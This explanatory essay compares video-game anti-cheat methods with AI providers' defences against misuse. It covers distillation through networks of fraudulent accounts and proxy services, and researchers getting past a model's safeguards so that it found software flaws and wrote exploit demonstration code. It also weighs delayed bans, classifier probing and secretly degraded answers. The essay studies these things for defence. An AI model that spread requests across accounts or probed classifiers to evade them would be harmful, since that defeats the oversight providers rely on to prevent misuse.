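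In March 2026, Valve banned 960,000 of these accounts in one day. Valve's Ido Magal confirmed the number and credited player reports. But SIH's *Valve Just Wiped Out Another Round of CS2 Farms* reports that the farms came back, and that Valve banned tens of thousands more accounts in each of several later sweeps. SIH makes software for people who trade Steam items, and most of its figures come from unofficial trackers. For one day in July, one tracker counted 3,854 bans and another counted 21,042.

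SIH's economic argument is still useful. An operator pays to set up each account and then waits for it to earn the money back:

profit per account = (weekly income × weeks before the ban) − cost of replacing the account

Suppose an account costs $15 and earns $1 a week. The operator makes $11 if Valve bans it after 26 weeks, but loses $11 if Valve bans it after four. Valve can therefore make farming unprofitable without catching every bot, as long as it bans accounts soon enough. SIH reports that the gap between sweeps shrank from months to weeks in 2026, and that one operator went from more than 250 accounts to about ten. It also says farms are usually running again a couple of weeks after a sweep, so at least some operators still expect to make money.

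The same reasoning applies less well to someone who cheats for fun. Activision said in May 2025 that it banned cheaters on new Call of Duty accounts within four matches on average. A cheater who pays $5 for an account would then pay $1.25 per match, which some people would consider a fair price.

### What ban counts leave out

Game companies like to publish ban counts because they are large and easy to understand. Activision banned more than 800,000 Call of Duty accounts in 2025, according to Windows Central (2025). For 2026, a July GamesRadar+ headline gave a total of over 263,000, but the Activision statement quoted in the article gives more than 293,000 through June.

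That is over a quarter below the average half-year in 2025. Cheating may have fallen, or Activision may have missed more of it. The phone checks may also have kept cheaters from making as many disposable accounts, so each cheater received fewer bans.

A rise in the number of bans can be ambiguous. The shooter Delta Force banned 116,764 accounts for abusing its economy in the week to 6 September 2026 (Kicevski, 2026, *Delta Force Reports 1,419 10-Year Bans*) and 222,521 in the week to 11 October (Kicevski, 2026, *Delta Force Issued 222,521 Economic-Security Account Bans for Oct. 5-11, 2026*). The weekly count nearly doubled in five weeks, but neither count shows how many offenders were left.

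A hypothetical game makes the problem easier to see. Suppose every banned cheater who wants to continue returns at once with a new account:

| | Active cheaters | Days before each ban | Bans in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Cheating doubles | 2,000 | 10 | 6,000 |
| Detection gets faster, but everybody returns | 1,000 | 5 | 6,000 |
| Detection gets faster, and half give up | 500 | 5 | 3,000 |

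The best result produces the same number of bans as the starting position. The worst produces twice as many, which the public could mistake for success.

Anthropic's ban counts have this weakness too. The roughly eightfold rise in bans between late 2025 and early 2026 could reflect more abuse, better detection or the same operators opening more accounts.

Shares of players are more informative than counts of bans. PCGamesN's *228,000 Call of Duty cheaters have been banned* quotes Activision's figure that less than 0.15% of players were in the separate matches it uses for suspected cheaters. This share includes innocent suspects and leaves out unsuspected cheaters, so it isn't the base rate of cheating. Even a small share of cheaters can affect many matches. If 0.15% of the players in ordinary matches were cheaters, and the cheaters were spread evenly, about 14% of 100-player matches would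 contain at least one.

EA's estimate of the share of matches that a cheater spoiled is closer to what players care about. The time before a ban is also useful, although Activision's average of four matches covers only the cheaters it caught. None of these measures shows whether banned people come back. To find out, a company could take a random sample of banned users and estimate how many returned within a month, using the same evidence that links accounts to one operator. It could also track the price of replacement accounts, as Collins and colleagues tracked the price of cheats. If that price rose while demand stayed the same, bans and identity checks would probably be working.

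### Suing the people who sell cheats

A game company can sue the seller of a cheat instead of banning its customers one at a time. Blizzard sued Bossland, a German company that made Honorbuddy, a bot for World of Warcraft. Bossland stopped defending the American case. *Do Cheaters Ever Win?*, an article on a University of North Carolina law journal's website, describes this as a strategy to hide Bossland's revenues and make the judgment harder to enforce in Germany.

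Without Bossland's records, Blizzard couldn't calculate its actual losses, so it asked for the legal minimum of $200 for each of 42,818 infringements, estimated as 36% of Bossland's American downloads. The court granted the full $8.56 million in 2017 and barred Bossland from selling its cheats in the United States, according to TorrentFreak (2017). A lawyer told Vice that assets outside the country were "almost always impossible to enforce against".

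Bossland gave up Honorbuddy and its bots for three other games after six years of legal disputes and court defeats, including in Germany. PCGamesN reports that Bossland blamed both the courts and Blizzard's improved scanning of players' computers, so the lawsuits may have worked partly because Honorbuddy was becoming harder to hide. Bossland kept selling some bots for other companies' games, at least for a while.

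Activision won more money from EngineOwning, another seller based in Germany, but achieved less. The defendants dropped out of the case, and in May 2024 the court awarded Activision $14.5 million. TorrentFreak's *Activision Wins $14.5m Judgment After EngineOwning Cheat Makers Bailed Out* reports that EngineOwning was still selling its latest Call of Duty cheat at the time. It had apparently moved to Dubai and said it would continue, according to PC Gamer's *Activision wins $14.5 million in lawsuit against Call of Duty cheat maker*.

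In May 2024, Bungie, which makes the shooter Destiny 2, won a jury verdict against the cheat seller AimJunkies. It was the first to hold a cheat maker liable for copyright infringement, but the damages were only $63,210, equal to the defendants' profits. Damages that only take back profits are a poor deterrent, because a seller who is caught still breaks even, and many sellers may never be caught.

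A separate arbitration awarded Bungie about $4.4 million. MMOBomb's *AimJunkies Still Has To Pay Bungie $4.3M For Copyright Infringement* reports that Bungie had received none of it more than a year later, and Insider Gaming found that AimJunkies still offered cheats for over 100 other games. AimJunkies dropped its last appeal in 2025. Its website was offline by then, according to TorrentFreak's *Bungie’s Copyright Battle Against Cheat Seller AimJunkies Ends with Final Capitulation*, so Bungie may have shut down the whole business after four years.

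Activision now pursues cheat sellers in large numbers. By September 2026, it said it had disrupted more than 375 resellers, sent over 80 demands to stop and helped shut down 31 main suppliers. *Call of Duty Just Took Their Modern Warfare Vs. Cheaters* (Parreno, 2026) reports that Activision filmed someone delivering a demand in person to Elocarry, a seller in Ohio, which then said it would stop selling. These totals have the same weakness as ban counts. Activision counts a reseller as disrupted if its cheat stops working, and several shops may sell the same cheat under different names. One supplier came back after weeks offline in 2025, but Activision then banned its customers and forced it to close again.

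The remaining market is large, though nobody knows how large. The research company Intorqa estimates that cheat subscriptions for 15 games bring in $3.5 billion a year. The top estimate from Collins and colleagues, for 80 Western websites, was $73.2 million. The two estimates cover different sellers, but they differ by a factor of nearly 50, which is too much to treat either as the size of the market.

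#### Criminal law in South Korea and China

Some countries treat selling cheats as a crime. South Korea changed its law in 2016, and MCV's *50 million KRW or 5 years in prison* reported a maximum penalty of five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won. But NextShark's *S. Korean lawmaker proposes imposing fines on video game hackers* gave the maximum in 2023 as one year in prison or a fine of 10 million won, and described a bill to raise the maximum to five years and also fine people who use cheats.

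The two reports may describe different offences. A passage of the law quoted by the firm Daeryun Law applies the five-year maximum to people who distribute unauthorised versions of a game, or programs for that purpose. Ordinary cheats probably carried the lower penalty.

Actual sentences can be even milder. In March 2024, a Korean court fined a man 9 million won for selling a cheat for the shooter Battlegrounds 212 times in 2018, according to Asia Business Daily's *A Fine Imposed on a 20-Year-Old for Selling Illegal Programs for Battlegrounds*. The fine was more than twice the approximately 4.2 million won he had earned, so it was a better deterrent than the verdict against AimJunkies, but it came over five years after the sales.

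Chinese police have gone further. In 2021, with help from the game company Tencent, they arrested ten people behind a cheat business that had made about $76 million. They also seized $46 million in assets and destroyed 17 cheats, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Tencent helps bust "world's biggest" cheating operation*. An earlier operation, in 2018, led to about 120 arrests over Battlegrounds cheats, according to Gizmodo. Seizing assets hurts a seller far more than an unpaid foreign judgment does, but China still had a large black market for games in 2026.

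For an AI company, the nearest equivalent to a cheat seller is a service that resells access to the company's models. Such a service has to advertise and take payments, so a lawsuit could disrupt it. The cases against Bossland and EngineOwning suggest that winning would achieve little if the service and its money were beyond the court's reach.

### How three companies allegedly copied Claude

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get access anyway. It says they generated over 16 million exchanges and used Claude's answers to train their own models.

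| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, using tools and computers, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
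| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its product plans |

Metadata is the information that accompanies a request, such as when and where somebody sent it.

The companies wanted more than finished answers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out reasoning that could have led to an answer, which would help train a model to reason the same way. It also had Claude grade answers, because a developer can use the grades to reward a new model for good answers. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's own reasoning.

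Anthropic detected MiniMax's collection while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

#### How the accounts stayed open

The companies bought access through proxy services, which resell Claude and other models. These services spread requests over many accounts, some with Anthropic directly and others through cloud companies. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

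The reported totals imply an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account. If a replacement account cost $5, all 24,000 would cost $120,000, or less than a cent per exchange, which is trivial for a company training a large AI model. If Anthropic had banned each account after 50 exchanges, collecting 16 million would have taken 320,000 accounts and $1.6 million. The $5 price is illustrative, and these totals leave out the cost of the requests themselves, but the comparison shows why banning accounts quickly matters as much as banning many of them.

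#### What gave the networks away

A single request could look harmless. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, as an ordinary business might. The requests became suspicious when hundreds of accounts sent variations tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

Anthropic then looked for signs that the accounts were run by the same operator. DeepSeek's accounts sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic also compared IP addresses. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own services.

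Similar patterns exposed Counter-Strike's farming bots. SIH reports that investigators traced 5,000 accounts from one sweep to eleven owners. Accounts with the same owner often had the same creation date, names from the same generator and identical decorations. They also played one another repeatedly in two-against-two matches, where a farm can fill every place with its own bots. In both cases, the operator needed automation to run so many accounts cheaply, and that automation made the accounts alike.

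An operator could make the accounts more varied, but that takes work. Varying 20,000 payment methods and schedules is harder than varying 20,000 names, so AI providers have good reason to look for the similarities that are hard to remove.

### Is distillation really misuse?

Anthropic has a stake in this case because it competes with the three companies and used the case to argue for restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Its post doesn't include the underlying records, and neither the post nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* includes a reply from the accused companies.

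The evidence for coordinated accounts seems strong, especially where other companies saw the same activity. Anthropic's broader claim, that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, is harder to support with these numbers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the total. They may have been valuable, but we can't tell from their number alone how much they improved DeepSeek's models.

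Distillation also differs from a break-in or a scam because an answer about data analysis doesn't obviously harm anyone. Anthropic bears the main direct loss, since a competitor gets a better model for less money. AI companies routinely distil their own models, and a critic could fairly describe distilling another company's model without permission as a commercial dispute over terms of service.

Anthropic replies that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, so people could use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That danger is real if the copy gains dangerous abilities, but it is indirect, and it depends on what the company that made the copy took from the original and how it released the result. Collecting virology answers might help with biological weapons in a way that collecting coding answers doesn't.

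How much intrusion is reasonable depends on what the provider is trying to prevent. Preventing a biological attack could justify reading flagged conversations or demanding proof of identity from honest customers. It is harder to justify the same measures to protect a company's lead over its competitors. To detect distillation, a provider can often start with payment records and the timing of requests, which reveal less about customers' work than their conversations do.

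### When the account is the cheapest part

Influence campaigns use accounts differently. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know its purpose, and used ChatGPT to help forge leaked documents. The Iranian operators used seven false journalist identities to publish or republish nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

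Losing a ChatGPT account was probably a minor inconvenience for either group. A research centre with real employees, or a journalist whose work editors have already published, takes much longer to replace. OpenAI could damage these too by naming the operations publicly, because editors and employees could then stop cooperating. A game company gains little from naming a cheater, who can choose another name.

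### Which remedies carry over to AI?

Identity checks make each new account harder to open. A text-message code is a small obstacle for most people, but it excludes anyone without a usable phone number. The check probably works better against a teenager with one banned account than against a proxy service. If phone numbers cost $1 each, buying 24,000 of them would add only about 0.15 cents to the cost of each exchange in Anthropic's case.

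Checking passports or other official documents would make accounts much harder to replace, since a network would need thousands of stolen or borrowed identities. A determined company could still pay people to open accounts in their own names. The checks would also exclude people who lack suitable documents, and dissidents or journalists with good reasons to stay anonymous, and the provider would have to protect the documents from theft. Requiring documents seems too much to demand of everyone who wants help with an email.

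Hardware checks transfer poorly to AI models because a company distilling a model can send its requests from rented servers, leaving the provider with no particular PC to ban. In games, these checks also exclude honest players whose PCs have outdated firmware, and PC Gamer reports recent problems with some older AMD graphics cards.

Verified access limits the stricter checks to people who need sensitive abilities. Anthropic already does this for some biologists. This approach excludes capable people who lack the right credentials, but people who don't need those abilities can use the model without showing a passport. Activision similarly uses its phone rule to require more of the players who have given the least proof that they will behave.

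But special access can attract fraud. Anthropic found that fraudulent accounts most often came through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened verification there. Verified access also does little against distillation or scams, because neither requires answers that a provider would reserve for experts.

Linking accounts carries over to AI better because it uses evidence a provider already has on its servers. It can also extend the penalty to an account the user cares about, even though the second account may be worthless. In July 2026, FACEIT, which runs ranked Counter-Strike matches, banned 12,478 accounts for multi-account abuse, mostly by skilled players who used a second account to face weaker opponents. It permanently banned the second accounts and suspended each owner's main account for a month. Insider Gaming's *FACEIT Issues Huge 12,478 Account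 Ban Wave in Anti-Smurfing Measure* reports that the suspension will rise to three months.

An AI provider could similarly act against a company's main business account when it finds that the company also runs a network of fake accounts. This wouldn't work against an operator with no legitimate account to lose.

The main danger of linking accounts is connecting people who only share a payment card or an internet connection. Some game companies punish players for associating with cheaters. The developer of the mobile shooter Critical Ops (2026) reports that it banned 5,158 accounts in 2025 for playing in a group with cheaters. Some of those players must have known what their teammates were doing, but an AI customer who shares a proxy service with a distillation company can't see that company's requests. The provider may be entitled to close the customer's account for breaking its rules on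 resale or location, but it shouldn't treat the customer as a participant in distillation.

Companies can also share indicators, details such as an internet address or payment method that help others recognise an operator. Anthropic shares them with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing matters more for AI than for most games because someone banned from Claude can often get a similar answer from another model, while a Valorant player who moves to Counter-Strike has to play a different game.

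When companies share indicators such as internet addresses and payment cards, an innocent person can be excluded from several services at once. The address may have passed to a new customer, or a thief may have used the card. A provider that receives an indicator should therefore investigate before banning the customer, because automatic bans would spread one company's mistake to all the others.

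## Should detection be secret and punishment delayed?

Quick bans make it expensive for cheaters to keep replacing accounts. But game companies sometimes recognise a cheater at once and wait days to act, because an immediate ban shows the cheat's developer what the company can detect. During the delay, other players have to put up with the cheater, and an innocent player who is banned by mistake has more trouble working out why. Waiting can be worthwhile against somebody who would otherwise cheat for months, but it is useless against AI misuse that needs only a few requests.

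### What an immediate ban gives away

Suppose a cheat has eight parts, and a game's anti-cheat recognises one of them. The cheat's developer makes eight versions, each with a different part rewritten, and runs each on a new account. If the game company bans all but one of the accounts within an hour, the developer knows which part the anti-cheat recognises and can sell a repaired version the same evening.

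Now suppose the company waits between one and three weeks, with a different wait for each account. The developer learns nothing in the first week, and for the next two can't distinguish an undetected account from one whose ban is still pending. By then the company has probably updated the game, so the test result may no longer apply.

In *Vanguard x VALORANT*, the Riot data engineer Chavez writes that Riot doesn't ban every cheater immediately, even when it could, because instant bans would let cheat developers "A/B test our detections", or compare two versions of a cheat to see which one survives. Delaying bans only slows this testing, and sellers quickly share the results through status pages like those that Collins and colleagues followed.

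Banning many customers at once also weakens an excuse that cheat sellers use. Vice's *'Warzone' Just Banned Over 50,000 Cheaters* quotes an anonymous game company employee who said that when one customer complains of a ban, the seller blames the customer for "playing too obvious". That excuse is much harder to believe when nearly everyone who bought the cheat loses an account on the same day.

Blizzard gave another reason for secrecy in a forum post to players of its shooter Overwatch around 2021, saying it preferred not to announce new detections so that it could catch people still using the detected cheats. At the time, Blizzard was banning about 1,000 accounts a week for cheating, and on the day of the post it banned more than 10,000 in one wave.

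In */dev*, a series of posts about League of Legends, the Riot developer mirageofpenguins reports that cheaters used to play more than 45 games before a ban. After Riot added Vanguard, this fell to fewer than ten, and most of the remaining delay was intentional. Riot also measures how many days it takes to detect a new cheat. If it bans people sooner, cheat developers update their cheats sooner, and Riot takes longer to detect the next version.

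Activision has moved towards faster bans. In December 2024, it said it was now banning accounts every hour. According to Yardbarker's *Black Ops 7 Ricochet Update*, the company later said it bans 97% of the cheaters it catches in Black Ops 7 within 30 minutes. But if fast bans helped cheat developers avoid detection, the number of uncaught cheaters could rise without changing the 97% figure.

Game companies can return the ranking points that players lost to a cheater before the ban, but they can't undo the ruined matches. Activision began returning points in 2025, initially for matches in the previous two weeks. It could also take points from people who had won alongside a cheater. Riot was planning a similar refund for Valorant.

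### Penalties that stop short of a ban

A studio can also let cheaters keep playing but reduce the harm they do. The security blog post *On non-technical video games cheat mitigations* argues that this lets the studio delay a ban much longer, which makes it harder for a cheat developer to work out how the studio detected the cheat.

Games can match suspected cheaters with one another. NCC Group describes trust scores that predict whether a player will cheat, typically from links to banned accounts. The game can then put players with low scores in the same matches. Call of Duty's Limited Matchmaking can move a player into a separate pool while staff investigate a sudden change in the account's behaviour or improbable results on a new account.

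If one member of a group is under suspicion, the whole group goes into the pool, so a suspect can't get out by joining friends. In September 2025, Activision said that more than 75% of the people in the pool were there only because someone else in their group was under suspicion. These players can return to normal matches by leaving the group, but a wrongly suspected player has to stay and probably meets more cheaters than before.

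#### Pokémon Go's hidden limits

In Pokémon Go, players walk around real places to catch creatures that appear on their phones. Cheaters fake their location or have a bot play for them. In 2017, the game's maker, Niantic, began restricting suspected accounts instead of banning them. Schneier explains in *Fraud Detection in Pokémon Go* that this made it harder for cheaters to know Niantic had discovered them.

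A reader of Schneier's blog, Jenny Juno, objected that the limits would be easier to hide from honest people than from bots. A bot can collect statistics on how the game treats it, which a person usually can't do. Suppose one encounter in 100 is with a rare creature, and restricted accounts never meet one. An operator whose bots have had 500 encounters without a rare creature can be fairly sure they are restricted, because that would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. A person who has 20 encounters a day can be much less sure after a week without one, because about a quarter of unrestricted players would meet no rare creature in 140 encounters.

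Niantic made its penalties more visible the following year. Engadget's *'Pokémon Go' cheaters now get three strikes before a ban* (2018) describes a warning and about a week of limited play for a first offence, a suspension of about 30 days for a second, and a permanent ban for a third. Niantic's *Three-Strike Discipline Policy* says the aim is to let offenders learn from their mistakes, though some offences still bring an immediate ban.

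#### Taking away a cheater's weapons

Ricochet can interfere with a cheat during the match. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Progress Report* (2022) describes three measures. Damage Shield makes a cheater's shots do very little harm. Cloaking hides honest players, their bullets and their sounds from the cheater. Disarm removes all the cheater's weapons, including fists. Activision studies how the cheat works while these measures are active, and bans the account afterwards.

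Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023) describes Hallucinations, decoys that copy the movements of a real player in the match. Honest players can't see them, but cheat software detects them as opponents. Activision uses them to confuse known cheaters and can place one near a suspect as a secret test. An aimbot that uses only the picture on the screen would presumably not react to them.

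Activision dropped another measure, Quicksand, which slowed cheaters down and sometimes scrambled their controls. It worked well in tests, but an opponent moving very slowly could distract honest players too.

Activision has published some results, but they don't isolate the effect of these measures. In August 2025, it used them on more than 55,000 cheaters, although it bans most cheaters as soon as it detects them. In 2022, players made fewer reports of cheating while the measures were active, but Activision acknowledged that ban waves might also explain the drop. In 2023, it said that it had restricted four players for every one whom other players reported. Reports are a poor comparison, though, because in 2025 over 60% of reports in Warzone were against console players, who rarely cheat according to Activision's data.

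The largest effect Activision reported came from a rule it enforced openly. Some players plug in a device that gives them an unfair advantage with a controller. Activision announced that it could detect these devices and began to warn and penalise their users. Within two weeks, use had fallen by 59%. Of those users, 57% didn't use a device again and the rest tried to. The real fall may be smaller, because Activision can count only the devices it detects, and sellers started looking for ways around the new check as soon as they heard of it. Still, the open warning probably persuaded many people to stop, which a hidden penalty can't do.

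Some of the measures also reveal that a cheat has been detected, which a delay is meant to hide. A cheater whose weapons disappear knows that something has gone wrong, and some have complained about it on social media. A cheat developer could use the disappearance, instead of a ban, to test whether a cheat is being detected. Cloaking and secret decoys should protect a detection method better, because the cheater may take longer to notice them.

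Riot decided against building special matches for cheaters. In an earlier */dev* post, mirageofpenguins called the idea amusing but said the team preferred to spend its time preventing cheats.

### Checking a detector that nobody can see

NCC Group calls secrecy one of the fundamental tools of anti-cheat, and Riot's experience supports this. In 2023, Riot hid traps for cheat programs in League of Legends. According to mirageofpenguins, each trap worked only once, because cheaters studied the resulting bans and soon found it. If Riot published its methods, cheat developers would defeat them faster than the company could invent new ones.

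But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how often a company bans innocent people. Riot says that false positives in League of Legends were below 0.01% of bans, which would be fewer than 18 people out of about 175,000 banned for cheating. That figure includes only bans that Riot reversed after deciding that the player hadn't cheated in the game, so it leaves out any innocent player whose appeal Riot rejected.

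The figure also leaves out stolen accounts, since somebody did cheat on them. According to Chavez, Riot eventually reverses 4% of cheating bans in Valorant because the account was stolen. That is at least 400 times the false-positive rate Riot gives for League of Legends. The two games may differ, but the owner of a stolen account is innocent too, so the smaller number alone understates how often innocent people lose access.

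A delay makes a mistaken ban harder to contest. In the EA forum post *About the logic issues of anti-cheating*, echa7s points out that a player banned hours or days after the detection may not realise what triggered the ban. When AMD's graphics driver caused bans in Counter-Strike 2, an immediate ban would have given players a clue, because they had just turned on a new feature. Few would have made the connection after three weeks. Fenwick warns that users who can't see the reasons for a decision may consider it arbitrary.

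A company can disclose a penalty without disclosing its detection method. Call of Duty players could already look up a restriction on the ban appeal website, as WIN.gg's *How to see if you're shadow banned in Call of Duty* explains. Since September 2025, the game has also notified them when their account goes into Limited Matchmaking, or when a friend's account affects the whole group. This gives cheat developers some information, but it also lets innocent players know there is a decision to contest. The company could also let an outside auditor check its error rates in confidence.

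### A thousand sessions or three

How much a delay matters depends on how long the abuse would otherwise continue. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of detecting misuse in each session and bans the account as soon as it does. A cheater who plans 1,000 sessions gets ten on average, so the ban prevents about 99% of the harm. Someone who needs only three sessions finishes undetected 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

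| Sessions needed | Finishes undetected, 10% chance per session | Finishes undetected, 50% chance per session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | Almost never |

If the company waits another 20 sessions before it bans the cheater, the cheater gets about 30 sessions in total, and the ban still prevents 97% of the harm. With the same wait, the three-session misuse finishes before the ban, even if the detector catches it. Without the wait, raising the chance of detection per session from 10% to 50% prevents 99.8% of the cheater's harm instead of 99%, but it reduces the short misuse's success rate from 73% to 12.5%.

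These figures assume that every session does equal harm, that the chance of detection is always the same, that sessions are independent and that a banned user can't return. The last two assumptions are especially doubtful. A detector might recognise one cheat in ten every time and the other nine never. The chance of detection in a first session would still average 10%, but bans would prevent only about 10% of the harm.

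If cheaters can return immediately, someone could complete all 1,000 sessions with about 100 accounts. In 2024, an account ready for ranked play in League of Legends cost about $1.99, so 100 would have cost about $200. The bans would then make cheating more expensive without preventing any of it.

### Which AI misuse can a provider watch?

For AI misuse, the number of chances to detect an abuser matters more than how long the abuse lasts. The break-in at a software supplier took only about 34 hours, but AI agents doing that much work would probably send a great many requests, and a detector might well flag one of them early. The provider would then have to act within hours, because a ban saved for a wave two weeks later would come too late. A detector would have only one chance to catch someone who needs a single dangerous answer about biology.

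Game companies' experience suggests that a provider should delay punishment and keep watching only when the next few requests will do little harm and are likely to reveal something useful. Distillation is the best candidate, because one more answer about coding adds very little to a rival's model, while a few more days of observation could reveal other accounts in the same network. Anthropic says that it gained "unprecedented visibility" of the whole process by detecting MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax launched its model, though it didn't say that it had deliberately let the campaign continue. Waiting too long would let the rival collect all the answers it needed.

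A provider could also watch an influence campaign briefly while it sets up false identities that have no readers yet. Those names could help other companies find the rest of the operation. Once the campaign starts publishing, each day of waiting lets it deceive more people.

A provider should stop a scam or a break-in as soon as it has good evidence, because the victims may never recover their money or data. The provider can't undo the theft of a password the way Activision returns lost ranking points. If someone is getting help with a biological weapon, the provider shouldn't delay at all to observe them. A company that knowingly keeps answering an abuser also bears some responsibility for what the abuser does next.

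A provider can sometimes stop the harm without closing the account. It could refuse the dangerous requests and leave the account open to learn who runs it, much as Disarm leaves a cheater in the match. But each refusal helps the abuser work out what the classifier recognises, as in Zhang and colleagues' test of blocking. A provider should still refuse when an answer could do serious harm, and observe silently only when the requests are safe to answer.

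### Answers that are secretly worse

As well as trying to detect illicit distillation, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for it, "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". It planned to build these safeguards into its products, its API and the models themselves.

The announcement left open how this would work. Anthropic could change the outputs for everyone in a way that makes little difference to ordinary users, for example by showing a summary of the model's reasoning instead of all of it. Or it could give worse answers to suspected accounts without telling them. Anthropic hasn't said it will do the second, which would be the closest equivalent to Ricochet's hidden measures.

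There is a reasonable case for secretly giving worse answers to an account that a rival uses to collect training data, rather than banning it. An operator who would have replaced a banned account may instead keep paying for data that makes the rival's model worse, and may not find out until after training.

However, some honest customers would also receive the bad answers. Suppose one account in 1,000 is distilling the model, and the detector catches 78% of distillers but wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. The provider would then degrade the answers of about 13 honest customers for each distiller it caught. A Call of Duty player whose weapons disappear will notice and may lose a match. A customer who gets a slightly worse answer may put faulty code into a product or rely on a mistaken summary of medical research, without any reason to suspect the provider.

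A distiller may be more likely than an honest customer to notice degraded answers, as with bots in Pokémon Go. A company that trains AI models has good reason to test its data, while a small business probably has nothing to compare its answers with. Degrading the answers to a whole account would also hurt unrelated customers who shared it through a proxy service.

Secrecy would also damage trust in answers that nobody had altered. A provider that suspects distillation could instead limit the account openly, as Anthropic did when it told Fable 5's users about a switch to an older model. It could also offer an appeal without revealing which signals raised its suspicion. The disadvantage is that the operator would learn of the suspicion sooner and might move to a new account, but honest customers would at least know when they weren't getting the model they had paid for.

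## Where does the comparison break down?

Stopping most cheating most of the time is good enough for a game company, but stopping most misuse may not be enough for an AI company, because a single successful attack can do lasting damage. The AI company's task is also harder because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing, and the victims rarely see the conversation. However, an AI company runs the tool that people are misusing, so it can refuse requests or decline to release a dangerous model, which is more control than any game company has over a cheat. It has this control only over hosted models, though, and the best open-weight models are only some months behind the best hosted ones.

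### When one success is enough

Games can survive a steady level of cheating. EA estimated that cheaters were spoiling more than one in 20 Battlefield 6 matches in early May 2026, and the game carried on. A company can ban a cheater and return the ranking points other players lost, and the next match can start fairly. The harm is also roughly proportional to the amount of cheating.

Some AI misuse is like this. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a campaign in Kenya that produced political tweets. Anthropic gave it the lowest of six ratings for reach because the tweets never got beyond fake accounts and local influencers. Missing a few campaigns like that would do very little harm.

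The damage from a break-in can be hard to undo. Criminals in the same report took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. A Russian espionage group took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Banks can replace stolen cards, but people's identity details mostly stay the same for life. Another attacker tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back.

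Reducing the risk of a disaster is also less satisfying than reducing cheating. If better detection cut the chance of a catastrophic attack from 2% a year to 1%, that would be a big improvement, but the chance of at least one such attack over ten years would still be about 10%.

Severity therefore makes detection harder, though only for the small part of AI misuse that can do this much damage. For that part, AI companies also can't rely on learning from real cases, as game companies do. VACnet improved because cheaters kept supplying new examples, each of which meant a bad match for somebody. An AI company can't wait for a few real biological attacks to give it examples for training its classifier.

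### How one bypass took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

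The US government heard about the Amazon report and applied export controls to both models on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern.

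Governments don't take games offline because of cheating. Collins and colleagues found cheats on sale for all eleven shooters they examined, and no government took any of them offline.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic also suspected that no company could yet make a model completely resistant to bypasses. It said that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, nobody could release a new one.

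There was also a case for intervening. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, argued that if people could easily bypass its safeguards, Fable could pose foreseeable risks to national security. Those risks might be large enough that a government would intervene if any other technology posed them.

The two sides disagree about how much one bypass reveals about the next. Anthropic's comparison with other models shows that this bypass did little harm. It can't rule out that someone would find a worse one, and an official who had just learned of a bypass in a three-day-old model had reason to worry. But outside testers, Anthropic and government teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch, and none had found a bypass that worked broadly. On the published evidence, the order looks excessive as a response to what Amazon found, though it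 is easier to defend as a precaution while experts studied the report.

#### The classifier that came back with it

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

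The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle an unfamiliar one. Even with the known technique, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get past the classifier aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Somebody who triggers a classifier dozens of times should also be fairly easy to notice.

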